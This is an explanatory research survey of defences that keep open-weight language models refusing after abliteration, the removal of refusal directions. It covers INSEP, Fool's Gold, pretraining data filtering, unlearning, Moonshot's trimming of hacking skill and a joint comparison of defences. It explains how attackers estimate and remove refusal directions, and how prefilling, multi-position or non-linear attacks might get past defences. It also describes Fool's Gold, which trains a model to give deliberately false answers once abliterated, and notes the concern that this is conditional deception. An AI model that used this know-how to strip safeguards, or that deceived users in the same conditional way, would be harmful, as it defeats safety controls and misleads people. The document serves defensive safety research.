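The assumption about the original checkpoint also conflicts with Muhamed and colleagues' suggestion that hosting platforms could apply DDO to community models before redistributing them. Many of those models are already public without the defence, so an attacker could download the undefended version and avoid the decoy.

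## Can harmful and harmless requests be made hard to tell apart inside the model?

Decoys and aliases leave the attacker a measurable signal that points in the wrong direction. INSEP, which Brugere and colleagues published in November 2026, shrinks the signal instead. It trains the model until harmful and harmless requests overlap along the refusal direction, while the model still refuses the harmful ones and answers the harmless ones.

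A mathematical result supports targeting this direction. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, proved that moving an activation along the difference in means shifts scores the same way for every linear classifier that predicts the concept better than a constant guess. An attacker can therefore use the difference in means to affect the linear signal a model uses for refusal without knowing which signal it is. If the difference nearly vanishes, the attacker has little left to estimate.

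### Measuring separability

Each activation has a position along the refusal direction, which is a single number. INSEP compares the positions of harmful and harmless requests with the ratio

separability = (harmful mean − harmless mean)² ÷ (harmful variance + harmless variance).

Suppose harmful requests average 4, harmless ones average 1, and each group has a variance of 1. Separability is then (4 − 1)² ÷ (1 + 1) = 4.5. If training moves the averages to 2 and 1.8 and the variances stay at 1, separability falls to 0.2² ÷ 2 = 0.02, and the two groups overlap almost completely.

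Without the division, training could close the gap just by shrinking every activation. Halving them all would turn the averages of 4 and 1 into 2 and 0.5, and the squared gap would drop from 9 to 2.25. But each variance would also drop from 1 to 0.25, so the ratio would be 2.25 ÷ (0.25 + 0.25) = 4.5, the same as before.

Training still lowers the ratio partly by spreading each group out. In four runs on Llama-3.2-1B, the gap shrank from 2.13 to 0.09 on average, while the standard deviation within each group grew from 0.39 to 1.33. Most of the drop in the ratio came from the smaller gap. If the spread had not changed, the gap would still have fallen from more than 5 standard deviations to about 0.2.

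### One training step

INSEP trains a small adapter and keeps the original weights fixed. At each of its 150 steps, it draws 128 harmful and 128 harmless requests at random and runs them through the current model. It finds the axis along which the harmful requests lie farthest from the harmless average, relative to their spread, and keeps the 64 requests of each kind that are easiest to separate along this axis. It then measures how separable these requests are along the refusal direction and adjusts the adapter to make them less so.

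Selecting requests matters because some harmful and harmless requests can be far apart even when the full groups overlap. Suppose four harmless requests sit at 0, 1, 2 and 3 on the axis, and four harmful ones at 2, 3, 6 and 7. With all eight requests, the separability is about 1.6. With only the two lowest harmless requests and the two highest harmful ones, it is 72, so an attacker who happened to use requests like these would get a clean estimate.

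There are about 10³⁷ ways to choose 64 requests from 128, too many to try. Brugere and colleagues sketch a proof that the best choice is always an unbroken run of requests once they are sorted along the axis. Each group has only 65 such runs, so the method can check all 65 × 65 = 4,225 pairs. It fixes the axis first because activations have thousands of dimensions, so some direction, possibly a meaningless one, will perfectly separate the two groups in any small batch.

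INSEP has to repeat the selection at every step because each adjustment changes which requests stand out. Training on a fixed selection could make those requests hard to tell apart but leave others easy to separate. INSEP also recomputes the refusal direction from each new selection, as an attacker would after the defence was in place. By default, it works on whichever layer separates the requests most at that step.

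This rule never stops, even when separation is at chance in every layer. Brugere and colleagues tried a version that ignores layers where the true labels separate the requests no better than random labels do. This version roughly matched the standard method on Qwen2.5-7B but did considerably worse on Mistral-7B.

### Keeping the original behaviour

Reducing separability alone could destroy the model's ability to refuse, so the loss also includes three terms for behaviour:

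L = 4 d/d₀ + 4 L_refuse + 2 L_answer + 2 L_prefill.

Here d is the current separability and d₀ is its value before training. Dividing by d₀ puts this term on a scale similar to the others.

L_refuse and L_answer train the model to reproduce the original model's refusals of harmful requests and its answers to harmless ones. Brugere and colleagues discard the original model's harmful answers and needless refusals, so the training never rewards them. Unlike training on extended refusals, this method adds no refusals that the original model lacked.

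L_prefill guards against prefilling by training the model to refuse after compliant openings such as "Sure, here is". The method redraws these openings at random from a pool of 86 at every step.

### Choosing the training requests

INSEP can make harmful and harmless requests hard to tell apart only if it trains on requests of the same kind, so Brugere and colleagues compared several training sets on Llama-3.2-1B. The smallest harmful set had 1,627 requests from three public benchmarks. They extended it to 5,056 by paraphrasing requests and by translating them into Chinese, Arabic or Japanese and back. They kept a new version only if one model classified it as having the same meaning as the original and another classified it as still unsafe. The largest set had 50,050 requests from the WildJailbreak collection.

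The smaller sets gave better results. The extended set, paired with ordinary instructions as the harmless requests, scored 0.813 for safety (one minus average harm) and 0.899 for willingness to answer harmless requests. The larger set, WildJailbreak's harmful requests paired with the same instructions, scored 0.821 and 0.772, so it gave about the same protection but made the model refuse more harmless requests.

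Brugere and colleagues had expected the variety of topics and wording to matter as well as size. The comparison is consistent with that but doesn't isolate the effect of variety, because the collections differ in many ways. Adding paraphrases and translations to the original 1,627 requests made little difference in this comparison. The extended set did slightly better with one method of selecting requests and slightly worse with another. The team used the extended set because it did better in a later search across models.

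### How can the model still refuse?

A model cannot refuse harmful requests and answer harmless ones if both produce identical activations everywhere. INSEP therefore has to hide the difference from the attacker's measurement without removing it.

Linear concept erasure deletes the difference between harmful and harmless requests, at least in the form that a linear classifier can use. *LEACE* shows that making the two groups' averages equal is both necessary and sufficient to defeat every linear classifier, and gives the smallest edit that does so. In one test, the method removed information about parts of speech, such as whether a word is a noun or a verb, from every layer of LLaMA 7B. The model's prediction error rose from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte of text, while removing random directions left it at 0.69, so the model had been using the erased information. Brugere and colleagues argue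 that erasing the difference between harmful and harmless requests would likewise remove refusal.

*LEACE* also raises the possibility that a model trained under such a constraint could get around it by storing the concept non-linearly. This would defeat an attempt to stop a model from using a person's gender, but INSEP depends on something similar. Its behavioural losses reward the model for distinguishing harmful from harmless requests, while its separability loss penalises the model for storing that distinction where abliteration would detect it.

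Two groups can overlap along the difference in means and still be easy to separate along another direction. Suppose one number averages 2 for harmful requests and 1.8 for harmless ones, with a variance of 1 in each group, and a second number averages 1.1 and 1.0, with a variance of 0.0001 in each. The difference in means is (0.2, 0.1), and the separability along it is about 0.03. Along the second number alone, it is 0.1² ÷ 0.0002 = 50. The difference in means points mostly towards the first number, where the gap is twice as large but the standard deviation is 100 times as large.

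### What remains after training

Brugere and colleagues found this pattern in Llama-3.2-1B. They measured separation by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen harmful request scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, so 1 is perfect separation and 0.5 is chance. They compared the difference in means with the whitened direction, which separates the groups better because it accounts for the spread of the activations. They then removed each direction and measured harm.

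| Llama-3.2-1B | Undefended | INSEP |
|---|---|---|
| Squared distance between averages | 5.06 | 0.05 |
| AUC, difference in means | 0.997 | 0.488 |
| AUC, whitened direction | 1.000 | 0.999 |
| Harm after removing the difference in means | 0.540 | 0.032 |
| Harm after removing the whitened direction | 0.395 | 0.036 |

The attacker's usual measurement fell to chance at telling harmful from harmless requests, but the whitened direction still separated them almost perfectly. Removing that direction didn't make the defended model comply with harmful requests either. Brugere and colleagues conclude that the direction tracks what the requests are about rather than whether the model will refuse, because it already separates them at the first layer, before any processing that could lead to a refusal. That explanation is incomplete for the undefended model, where removing the whitened direction raised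 harm from 0.08 to about 0.40.

The protection also held when the attacker used harmful requests from a collection that INSEP had not trained on. The AUC along the difference in means rose to 0.65, but harm was 0.033, compared with 0.489 for the undefended model.

It is less clear how the defended model represents refusal. As with decoys, removing the exact difference in means would leave linear classifiers at that layer with no lower expected loss than a constant guess, a result from *LEACE*. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* points out that a linear score can still rank the two groups usefully, as measured by AUC, when their averages are equal. The attacker may also no longer find the exact direction. Directions estimated from separate sets of requests had a cosine similarity of 0.99 in the undefended model but only about 0.8 in the defended one, so an attacker's estimate depends more on which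 requests are in the sample.

The model may also use a non-linear signal. Non-linear classifiers separated harmful from harmless requests with an AUC of at least 0.949 in every defended model. This shows that the information is present, but not that refusal depends on it.

Alternatively, the model may detect harmfulness at an earlier point in the prompt. INSEP changes activations at the final token, which comes after the user's request and marks where the reply begins. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues found that activations at the last token of the request cluster by whether the request is harmful, even when the model answers it, whereas activations at the prompt's final token cluster by whether the model will refuse.

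Zhao and colleagues also asked models whether a harmless request could cause harm. Pushing activations along the harmfulness direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while pushing them along the refusal direction generally did not. A model with INSEP might therefore still represent harmfulness at the earlier token and use it once the reply begins, though nobody has tested this.

### Which parts of the method matter

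Brugere and colleagues retrained Qwen2.5-7B with INSEP, leaving out parts of the method. The table gives the composite score, harm under two abliteration attacks and the share of direct replies. The first row, for the undefended model, comes from their main test.

| Qwen2.5-7B | Composite | Harm, basic abliteration | Harm, Heretic | Direct replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 0.471 | 0.801 | 0.847 | 0.987 |
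| Full INSEP | 0.878 | 0.052 | 0.076 | 0.995 |
| Random selection of requests and layers | 0.856 | 0.110 | 0.066 | 0.986 |
| No refusal loss | 0.798 | 0.263 | 0.156 | 0.985 |
| No prefill loss | 0.774 | 0.270 | 0.181 | 0.989 |
| No separability loss | 0.705 | 0.381 | 0.439 | 0.992 |
| No separability loss, random selection | 0.692 | 0.430 | 0.381 | 0.994 |
| No answer loss | 0.486 | 0.030 | 0.063 | 0.577 |

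The separability loss contributes more to safety than any other single part of the method, but training the model on its own refusals and answers, including refusals after a compliant opening, also helps. Without the loss or the deliberate selection of requests, this training still cut harm under basic abliteration from 0.801 to 0.430, about half of the full method's reduction.

The elaborate selection of requests adds less. Replacing it with random selection lowered the composite score by 0.022, not much more than the variation between training runs, but it doubled harm under basic abliteration.

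The model trained without the answer loss has the lowest harm in the table under both attacks, but only because it often fails to give a proper reply. Its composite score is barely above that of the undefended model.

The prefill loss protects against basic abliteration as well as prefilling. Removing it raised harm under basic abliteration from 0.052 to 0.270. It may help because it teaches the model to refuse after the reply has begun, past the point where the attacker measures the refusal direction.

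### Attacks that INSEP may not stop

The standard version of INSEP protects only the final token of the prompt. On Llama-3.2-1B, an attacker who could also search the four tokens before that one raised the worst-case harm to 0.328. Brugere and colleagues trained a version that covers all five positions, which reduced this to 0.133, compared with 0.795 for the undefended model. That version needed 500 training steps instead of 150, and the training required grows with each position.

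INSEP also reduces separation along only one direction at a time. Wollschläger and colleagues found that a model can have several refusal directions. INSEP's repeated selection may reach some of them in turn, but Brugere and colleagues have not tried to collapse them at the same time. In their tests, an attack that removes many local directions was the most harmful one against INSEP on four of the eight models. In the method's favour, they cite Joad and colleagues, who report that different refusal directions have nearly the same effect on whether a model refuses.

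A non-linear attack is another risk, since curved boundaries still separate harmful from harmless requests so well. Brugere and colleagues know of no weight edit that finds refusal this way, but they expect one. Such an edit may be hard to build; *LEACE* conjectures that nobody can generally hide a concept from every non-linear classifier without damaging the rest of the information. But an attacker would only have to disrupt whatever signal the later layers use to refuse.

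The most immediate gap is that INSEP has not been tested against an attacker who uses optimisation to search the defended model for a refusal direction. Such a search selects a direction by its effect on the model's replies, so it could succeed even where the difference in means is close to zero. INSEP also gives almost no protection against harmful fine-tuning, which needs no refusal direction.

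## What if the defence changes what the model can give once refusal is gone?

The defences described so far all try to keep a model refusing, and each either fails against some stronger attack or has not been tested against one. A developer can instead assume that someone will remove the refusals, and change the answers the model then gives. *Fool's Gold* (Russinovich, 2026) trains a model to give fluent but wrong answers to hazardous requests, but only after abliteration. Other developers filter hazardous material out of the training text, so that the model has less to reveal.

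### Answers that turn false after the attack

Fool's Gold borrows from computer security. A honeypot is a fake system that draws in intruders, and honeywords are false passwords stored beside the real ones, so that a thief who steals the list can't tell which will work. Russinovich puts the false material inside the model's weights. He aims to make a large share of the answers wrong, but not all of them. If nothing marks which are wrong, the attacker has to check them all, and acting on a bad answer about chemical or biological hazards wastes time and money.

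The first step is to abliterate the original model and collect its answers to hazardous requests it used to refuse. The abliterated model then rewrites each answer, changing one critical detail, such as a quantity or the order of two steps, but keeping the topic, tone and length. Automated checks discard any rewrite with a disclaimer or another telltale sign.

The training has to tie these false answers to the abliterated state and keep them out of normal use. It therefore simulates abliteration, removing the refusal direction from what the layers write to the residual stream, and re-estimates the direction every 100 steps. The loss has three parts:

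L = L_false + L_refuse + 2 L_harmless.

- L_false is high when the model, with the direction removed, gives a low probability to the false answer.
- L_refuse is high when the intact model gives a low probability to the original model's refusal.
- L_harmless is the KL divergence between the intact model and the original on harmless requests.

ReFAT's loss has much the same shape, except that ReFAT trains the damaged model to refuse.

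The two-number model shows how one set of weights can hold both behaviours, refusing and answering falsely. In that model, abliteration moves a hazardous request from (4, 3) to (0, 3). If no hazardous request has a first number of 0 in the intact model, later layers can learn to refuse at (4, 3) and answer falsely at (0, 3). A real model may rely on a less clear-cut signal.

After 300 steps the model gives false answers some of the time, but it still has the knowledge to give correct ones. A second stage works on those. Russinovich abliterates the current model, samples 16 answers to each training request, and has a language model judge which would fail and which are usable. He then applies direct preference optimisation, which trains on pairs of answers to the same request:

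L = −log σ(0.1 × [log(P(f) ÷ P₀(f)) − log(P(u) ÷ P₀(u))]).

Here f is the flawed answer and u is the usable one. P is the probability that the model gives an answer under simulated abliteration, P₀ is the same probability for a fixed reference copy, and σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The loss falls as the flawed answer gains probability relative to the usable one. The two constraints on normal behaviour apply throughout. Russinovich repeats this for up to eight rounds and stops early if the model starts refusing too many harmless requests.

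Both stages matter. On Qwen3-14B, the second stage without the first left the rate of flawed answers close to that of the undefended model.

### The marker experiment

Russinovich tested the mechanism with a harmless marker, "ABLITERATED!", in place of the false answers. He trained Qwen3-14B to open its replies with the marker, either under simulated abliteration or with the model intact. Both versions had the same constraints on normal behaviour. He trained each version with three seeds, ran a new abliteration on each trained model, and measured the marker's average probability on 101 requests not used in training.

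| How the model learned the marker | Marker in normal use (%) | Marker after abliteration (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Under simulated abliteration | 0.55 | 99.98 |
| Ordinary training | 78.31 | 0.14 |

The second row rules out the simplest alternative explanation, that anything trained into the model survives abliteration, because abliteration almost wiped out the marker the model had learned in the ordinary way. One seed accounts for nearly all of the 0.55 per cent in the first row, with 1.64 per cent against less than 0.004 per cent for each of the other two.

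The constraints on normal behaviour are also necessary. In an earlier test, a model trained under simulated abliteration with neither constraint produced the marker in normal use on all 64 training requests. Adding either constraint stopped this.

This experiment shows that a model can be trained to produce a particular behaviour once it is abliterated. However, it tested only one model, and the behaviour was a fixed phrase, which is much easier to learn than a plausible error in a technical answer. A separate test is needed to find out whether training works equally well for false answers.

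### How often the answers fail

Russinovich applied Fool's Gold to eight models and then ran a new abliteration on each defended model. He accepted an attack only if the attacked model refused no more than 20 per cent of test requests and still wrote coherent text, so that a failed attack would not be counted as a successful defence. GPT-4.1 then checked whether the answers to hazardous requests kept out of training contained a fatal flaw, meaning an error that makes the procedure fail as written without a layperson knowing why.

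| Model | Fatally flawed answers, undefended (%) | Fatally flawed answers, Fool's Gold (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 13.6 | 20.2 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 13.0 | 50.8 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 6.9 | 65.4 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 9.8 | 51.1 |
| Qwen3-14B | 18.6 | 89.9 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 45.2 | 72.6 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 1.8 | 85.7 |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 6.4 | 61.7 |

Seven models passed the criteria that Russinovich had set in advance, which included a wrong-answer rate of at least 40 per cent, and Qwen3.5-9B failed. The seven models' rates ran from 51 to 90 per cent, which was 27 to 84 points above the undefended models. The abliterated gpt-oss-20b gets nearly half of these answers wrong without the defence, so the defensive training accounts for only part of its 72.6 per cent rate.

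The table probably overstates the gains. An expert who relabelled a sample without seeing the judge's verdicts confirmed 86 per cent of the fatal flaws the judge had found, but found fatal flaws in about 40 per cent of the answers the judge had passed. The judge had missed 17 of the 22 flawed answers from undefended models but only 6 of the 39 from defended ones. Russinovich estimates that correcting for the judge's errors would roughly halve the gains, though every audited model that passed would still show some gain.

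In normal use, the defended models refuse harmful requests about as often as before, and none lost more than two points on the mathematics test GSM8K. They turn away slightly more harmless requests. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average score for denying such requests rose by 0.006 to 0.092, against a limit of 0.10.

Fool's Gold would look like a near-total failure on the usual safety measures, because the model complies. In 14 of 16 comparisons after abliteration, the defended models' StrongREJECT scores were within 0.18 of the undefended models' scores. This makes it harder to compare defences, but it also means that an attacker who relies on such a score sees little sign of the defence.

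A wrong answer can still contain correct parts, so an attacker can try to find them by asking many times and comparing the answers. In a test on 24 requests per model, this method reconstructed a fully correct procedure for 8 per cent of requests with Qwen3-14B, 25 per cent with Gemma-4-31B and 62.5 per cent with Qwen3.5-27B. It works when the correct details recur and the errors vary, which is why the training rewrites falsify the same detail in the same way each time. For Qwen3.5-27B, Fool's Gold therefore makes a single answer unreliable but protects much less against an attacker who compares many answers.

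The defence also doesn't protect against jailbreak prompts. When Russinovich used them on the defended Qwen3-14B without abliterating it, 18.6 per cent of the answers had fatal flaws, about the same as the 20 per cent for the original model.

### Objections to planting false answers

Wrong instructions can themselves be dangerous. A fatal flaw means only that the procedure fails, and a failed attempt with hazardous materials may injure the person making it or people nearby. In a sample of answers from abliterated models with Fool's Gold, 6.9 per cent were potentially more hazardous because of their errors, compared with 1.3 per cent of naturally flawed answers from undefended models. Among the 1,408 rewritten answers prepared for training, the figure was 8.8 per cent.

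Russinovich concedes this. He screened out such answers while training Qwen3.5-122B but checked most of the other models only afterwards, and he has released none of them. He says safe deployment would need stronger independent supervision of the false content than his study provides. Fool's Gold is therefore a demonstration, and no developer should ship it in its current form.

A second worry is that the developer is deliberately training the model to deceive. Safety researchers mostly study hidden conditional behaviour as a threat, and the same training could make a model mislead people under other conditions. People who downloaded a ready-made abliterated copy would also get confident falsehoods, even though they hadn't attacked the model themselves.

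Some of the falsehoods also appear outside hazardous topics. On questions about ordinary laboratory protocols, abliterated gpt-oss-20b gave correct answers 9.8 percentage points less often with the defence than without it, and specific wrong answers 6.2 points more often. Across seven models, correct answers fell by an average of 2.9 points.

Russinovich proposes disclosure through a notice in the released model's card and some signal of origin, which would be needed to warn users of edited copies. He also publishes methods for detecting the behaviour alongside the method for training it. Disclosure needn't defeat the defence, because users who know that some answers are false still don't know which ones. But the people who need the notice are users of abliterated copies, and whoever uploads such a copy can leave the notice out.

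The objection about outside knowledge bears on whether the defence works at all, because someone who already knows the correct answers can spot the false ones. Russinovich leaves that person out of his threat model, reasoning that they already have what the defence withholds. For everyone else, he treats checking as extra work. On Qwen3-14B, an attacker able to check half of the critical details would assemble a correct procedure for 16 per cent of requests, and one able to check all of them would do so for 42 per cent. The second attacker would fail on the rest because the model never produced some of the correct details, however often it answered.

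This reply works well against an attacker who can only check answers, but much less well against one who can look things up or consult another model. When Russinovich retrained the abliterated Qwen3-14B on unverified answers from a different abliterated model, the share of fatally flawed answers fell from 83 to 30 per cent. Retraining on deliberately false answers brought no improvement, so the gain came from the information in the other model's answers. Fool's Gold also requires that no undefended version of the model be public, since an attacker could abliterate that version instead.

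### Leaving the knowledge out

Fool's Gold leaves hazardous knowledge in the weights, and the defended models answered multiple-choice questions about that knowledge as well as they had before the defence. Pretraining data filtering, by contrast, aims to keep the model from learning it.

Abliteration can't supply facts that are missing from the model's weights. The edit only subtracts the refusal direction, which the attacker estimates using the original weights and a set of questions without answers. When asked for a missing fact, the abliterated model will attempt an answer, but it will have to guess.

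In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) filtered training data so that their language models would know little of the biology relevant to weapons. They trained the models, which had 6.9 billion parameters, from scratch on 550 billion tokens. Their filter first searched every document for terms from a blocklist, which a language model had compiled from 24,453 documents on the subject. About 92 per cent of the pretraining documents passed this search. O'Brien and colleagues either discarded all the rest or had a small classifier decide which to keep, so that harmless biology papers could stay in. The classifier used less than 1 per cent as much computation as training did.

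They measured the result with harmless questions, on subjects such as virology, that stand in for dangerous knowledge. The published multiple-choice test is easy to game by always choosing the longest answer, which scores 46 per cent. So they dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and added a second test with the options hidden. On the second test, the filtered models did no better than chance. Their general abilities showed no loss.

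O'Brien and colleagues did not abliterate these models, and could hardly have done so, because they skipped the later training that teaches a model to follow instructions. In their closest test, they disturbed the activations to draw out correct answers. This worked surprisingly well on multiple-choice questions but failed when the options were hidden. They suspect that the models had learned tricks for multiple choice from the disturbance. For abliteration itself, the case for filtering rests on the argument about what the edit can contain, which is strong provided the knowledge really is absent.

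We can't safely assume that every filter removes the capability it targets. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, removed material on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from the training data of models at Anthropic. This cut the above-chance part of the score on a test of harmful capabilities by 33 per cent, leaving two thirds of it. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, cite a study that found filtering ineffective in gpt-oss. They read the evidence as showing that filtering works best when it removes an entire field of science or engineering, works less well for niche topics, and doesn't durably change tendencies such as toxicity or the readiness to refuse. They also ask whether a model could work out a dangerous capability from harmless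 facts that no filter would remove.

A developer who filters therefore still needs refusal training for whatever is left, and abliteration still removes it.

### What documents and tools can restore

A filtered model can still answer questions about a subject removed from its training data if the relevant text is in its prompt. O'Brien and colleagues had another model write a question on each of 1,000 biology paper abstracts, and the filtered models did well when they were given the abstract. The filtering was designed to preserve general abilities such as reading comprehension. Anyone who runs an open-weight model can paste in a paper or connect a search tool, and a model that has also lost its refusals will help them use the information.

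O'Brien and colleagues reply that the model adds little if a search tool can find the information, because a person could search for it directly. This is a fair point about a fact stated in an abstract, but it is less convincing for material that takes expertise to understand or combine, where a capable model could save a novice a great deal of work.

### Filtering compared with unlearning

Unlearning is meant to remove knowledge from a model that already has it. The developer usually trains on two sets of text at once. The loss penalises the model for showing the unwanted knowledge or processing it in the usual way on the first set, and for any change on the second. Representation Rerouting, which O'Brien and colleagues call circuit breaking, does this by making the model's activations on hazardous text perpendicular to the original ones while keeping those on harmless text the same.

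Unlearning is practical because it works on a finished model, whereas filtering requires training a new one. But unlearning may only suppress the knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues retrained both kinds of model on Wikipedia articles that had nothing to do with biological threats. The models unlearned with Representation Rerouting soon recovered the suppressed knowledge, while the filtered models learned nothing relevant. The unrelated articles can't have taught the first group the answers, so the knowledge must have remained in their weights.

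Models with Representation Rerouting failed to answer questions about hazardous biology even with the abstract supplied, a case that filtering can't handle. They failed because the defence disrupts the processing of such text wherever it comes from. Each method makes up for some of the other's weaknesses, and the two together also withstood disturbances of the activations better than either did alone. No combination withstood an attacker who both retrained the model and supplied the documents.

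O'Brien and colleagues also tried to go beyond keeping the model ignorant by teaching it false biology. They had a language model rewrite the hazardous documents with errors and mixed these into the last phase of training. The false documents gave no convincing improvement over filtering and often raised the models' scores on the hazardous questions. The researchers suspect that text resembling biology helped the models guess, and that errors introduced one document at a time did not produce a coherent false belief. Fool's Gold avoids this problem by training the model to answer falsely while leaving its underlying beliefs unchanged.

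*The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) describes an approach between the two, in which a developer can steer hazardous knowledge into a small set of parameters during training and delete those parameters before release. One training run then yields a complete model for trusted users and a reduced one for the public.

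### The price of putting knowledge back

In the filtering study, the filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of retraining on 305 million tokens of relevant text, more than ten times what earlier defences had withstood. This is a narrower result than Stephen Casper's claim, in the University of Oxford's announcement of the study, that the model "had no basis for acquiring dangerous capabilities, even after further training attempts". Maiwald and colleagues treat up to 10,000 steps as the amount of retraining needed to recover the lost performance, yet they put the price of such a run at under 100 dollars.

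Developers of biological models often filter viruses out of the training data before publishing the weights. Maiwald and colleagues, several of them at the UK's AI Security Institute, studied protein models, which learn from sequences of amino acids much as language models learn from words. They trained models of 8 million to 3 billion parameters on data with and without viral proteins and their close relatives.

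Filtering out viral proteins had the intended effect, and the effect was greater in larger models. One test measured the rank correlation between the models' predictions about mutations and laboratory results, where 1 means that the two orderings match exactly. In the largest model, filtering lowered the correlation for viral proteins by 0.124 and left it unchanged for other proteins. As the models grew from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, the filtered ones improved 36 per cent as much as the unfiltered ones on viral proteins, and 99 per cent as much on all others. Most of the loss was on retroviruses, while results for the family that includes influenza barely changed.

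Retraining on the missing sequences then restored the performance almost entirely. The most expensive case, the 3-billion-parameter model, took 12 to 20 hours on one high-end graphics processor and cost 47 to 79 dollars. By the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token, this retraining took less than 0.5 per cent of the computation used to train the model. The AI Security Institute's *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026) calls the safeguard "effective and selective, but not necessarily durable", and notes that developers have sometimes cited filtering to justify releasing weights.

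Protein models are a hard case for filtering, because their missing knowledge consists of sequences that an attacker may already have as a tidy dataset. The equivalent data for a language model takes more effort to gather, and some attackers lack the skill to train on it, though the computing cost will deter almost nobody. Filtering therefore makes an attacker do more work than abliteration requires, since they must find answers in bulk rather than just a list of questions.

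### Moonshot's trimmed hacking skills

Hacking is difficult to filter because the same knowledge serves attack and defence, and much of it is ordinary programming. The Chinese company Moonshot tried a form of filtering on Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model with about 3 trillion parameters. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as a further-trained version of Kimi K3, so this was not a pretraining filter. Maier's *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026) reports that Moonshot had noticed the model getting better at exploiting software flaws as training went on. The company traced the improvement to security material in the general training data and security tasks in the reinforcement learning, removed both, and kept the ordinary coding tasks.

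The cuts had a modest effect on Moonshot's in-house test of exploiting real software flaws, reported in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026). The released model solved 81 per cent of the tasks, compared with 90.5 per cent for a version trained without the cuts and 33.3 per cent for its predecessor, Kimi K3. The cuts doubled the failure rate, from 9.5 to 19 per cent, but the released model kept more than four fifths of the improvement over Kimi K3. Much of the remaining ability probably comes from general programming skill, which no filter could remove without ruining the product.

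Moonshot justifies its approach by comparison with other models, not by claiming absolute safety. According to Maier, the company wants to avoid advancing the limit of what any available model can do in cyberattacks, and says that closed models released at least three months earlier are still better at them. It also argues that open weights help defenders, for instance when they check old, rarely examined code for security flaws. However, a closed model's host can watch for misuse and cut off a user, so a downloadable model that matches its skill a few months later does not carry the same risk. Abliterating K3.1 Pro would remove its refusals and should leave its remaining hacking skill largely intact.

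## Which defences hold up in joint tests and against retraining?

Most of the evidence for defences that preserve refusal comes from the researchers who developed them, who chose different models, attacks and judges. In November 2026, Brugere and colleagues published a joint test. They trained the same eight models, with 1 to 14 billion parameters, with each of seven defences and ran the same five attacks on every resulting model. In the earlier studies they surveyed, no defence had been tested against more than one kind of abliteration or compared with more than four other defences.

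Four of the seven target abliteration directly: INSEP, which makes harmful and harmless requests overlap along the refusal direction, and ART, ReFAT and AMRA. The other three have broader aims. LAT trains a model while disturbing its activations. Representation Rerouting, also called circuit breakers, diverts the activations that harmful text produces, which can disrupt a harmful answer even after it has begun. Booster aims to slow down harmful fine-tuning. At each training step it estimates how much one step of harmful fine-tuning would teach the model, and adds that amount to the loss:

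L = L_safe + λ [h(w) − h(w′)].

Here h is the loss on harmful answers, w is the current weights, and w′ is the weights after one simulated harmful step. The bracket is large when a single step helps the attacker a lot, so training that shrinks it slows the attacker's initial progress.

### The joint ranking

The composite score combines low harm under attack, the quality of the model's replies and its retained MMLU accuracy. The table shows the score averaged across the models, first with harm averaged over the five attacks and then with harm from whichever attack worked best.

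| Defence | Composite (mean harm) | Composite (worst harm) | Models scoring below the undefended version (mean harm) |
|---|---|---|---|
| INSEP | 0.799 | 0.741 | 0 of 8 |
| Representation Rerouting | 0.563 | 0.323 | 3 of 8 |
| ART | 0.556 | 0.403 | 2 of 8 |
| LAT | 0.517 | 0.215 | 2 of 8 |
| Booster | 0.474 | 0.225 | 3 of 8 |
| Undefended | 0.469 | 0.170 | – |
| ReFAT | 0.391 | 0.230 | 5 of 8 |
| AMRA | 0.378 | 0.326 | 4 of 7 |

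AMRA has only seven results because it edits three matrices separately that one of the models, Phi-4, stores as one.

INSEP ranked first on all eight models when harm was averaged, and on seven when the attacker could choose the best attack. The exception was Mistral 7B, where Representation Rerouting scored 0.581 and INSEP scored 0.559, but only 62 per cent of the replies from the model with Representation Rerouting were coherent.

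Every other defence lowered the scores of at least two models. Sometimes the training badly damaged the model. Booster scored 0.039 on Mistral 7B because only a tenth of the model's replies were coherent, although Booster scored slightly higher than the undefended version on Gemma-2-2B.

Representation Rerouting ranked second, with large gains on some models and almost none on others. It raised the composite score of Llama-3.2-1B from 0.376 to 0.766. On Qwen3-14B, harm under basic abliteration was 0.651 with the defence and 0.647 without it. The default settings, which come from the inventors' own code, apparently had little effect on that model.

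Better settings helped on Qwen2.5-7B, but only against some attacks. Brugere and colleagues tried 100 configurations there, and the best raised Representation Rerouting from 0.459 to 0.763. That version held harm below 0.04 under four of the five attacks. Under the fifth, basic abliteration, harm was 0.824, about the same as with no defence. An attacker who used that one attack would bring the composite down to

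(1 − 0.824) × 0.935 × (0.782 ÷ 0.786) ≈ 0.16.

Despite its automated search, Heretic reached a harm score of only 0.011 on the same model. A more elaborate attack is not always stronger, so developers have to test simple attacks too.

### How fair was the test to INSEP's rivals?

Brugere and colleagues invented INSEP, chose the attacks and wrote the scoring formula. At least two of their choices probably helped INSEP, besides the overlap between the attackers' requests and INSEP's training requests.

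INSEP trains against prefilling, and most of its rivals do not. Adding the same training to ReFAT on Qwen2.5-7B cut harm under prefilling from 0.532 to 0.199, so some of INSEP's advantage comes from a component that other defences could adopt. Most of the advantage remains when prefilling is left out of the score, with INSEP averaging 0.789 and its nearest rival, ART, 0.540. On the same measure, ART is slightly ahead on Mistral 7B, by 0.621 to 0.615.

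The other concerns how strongly ART was trained. Its published learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, is meant for retraining all of a model's weights, but Brugere and colleagues trained a small adapter. They found the published rate too low for an adapter. They raised it on Llama-3.2-1B and Qwen2.5-7B and kept it on the other six models. ART was therefore probably undertrained on those six, which include the two models where it scored worst, Qwen3-14B (0.370) and OLMo-2-13B (0.452).

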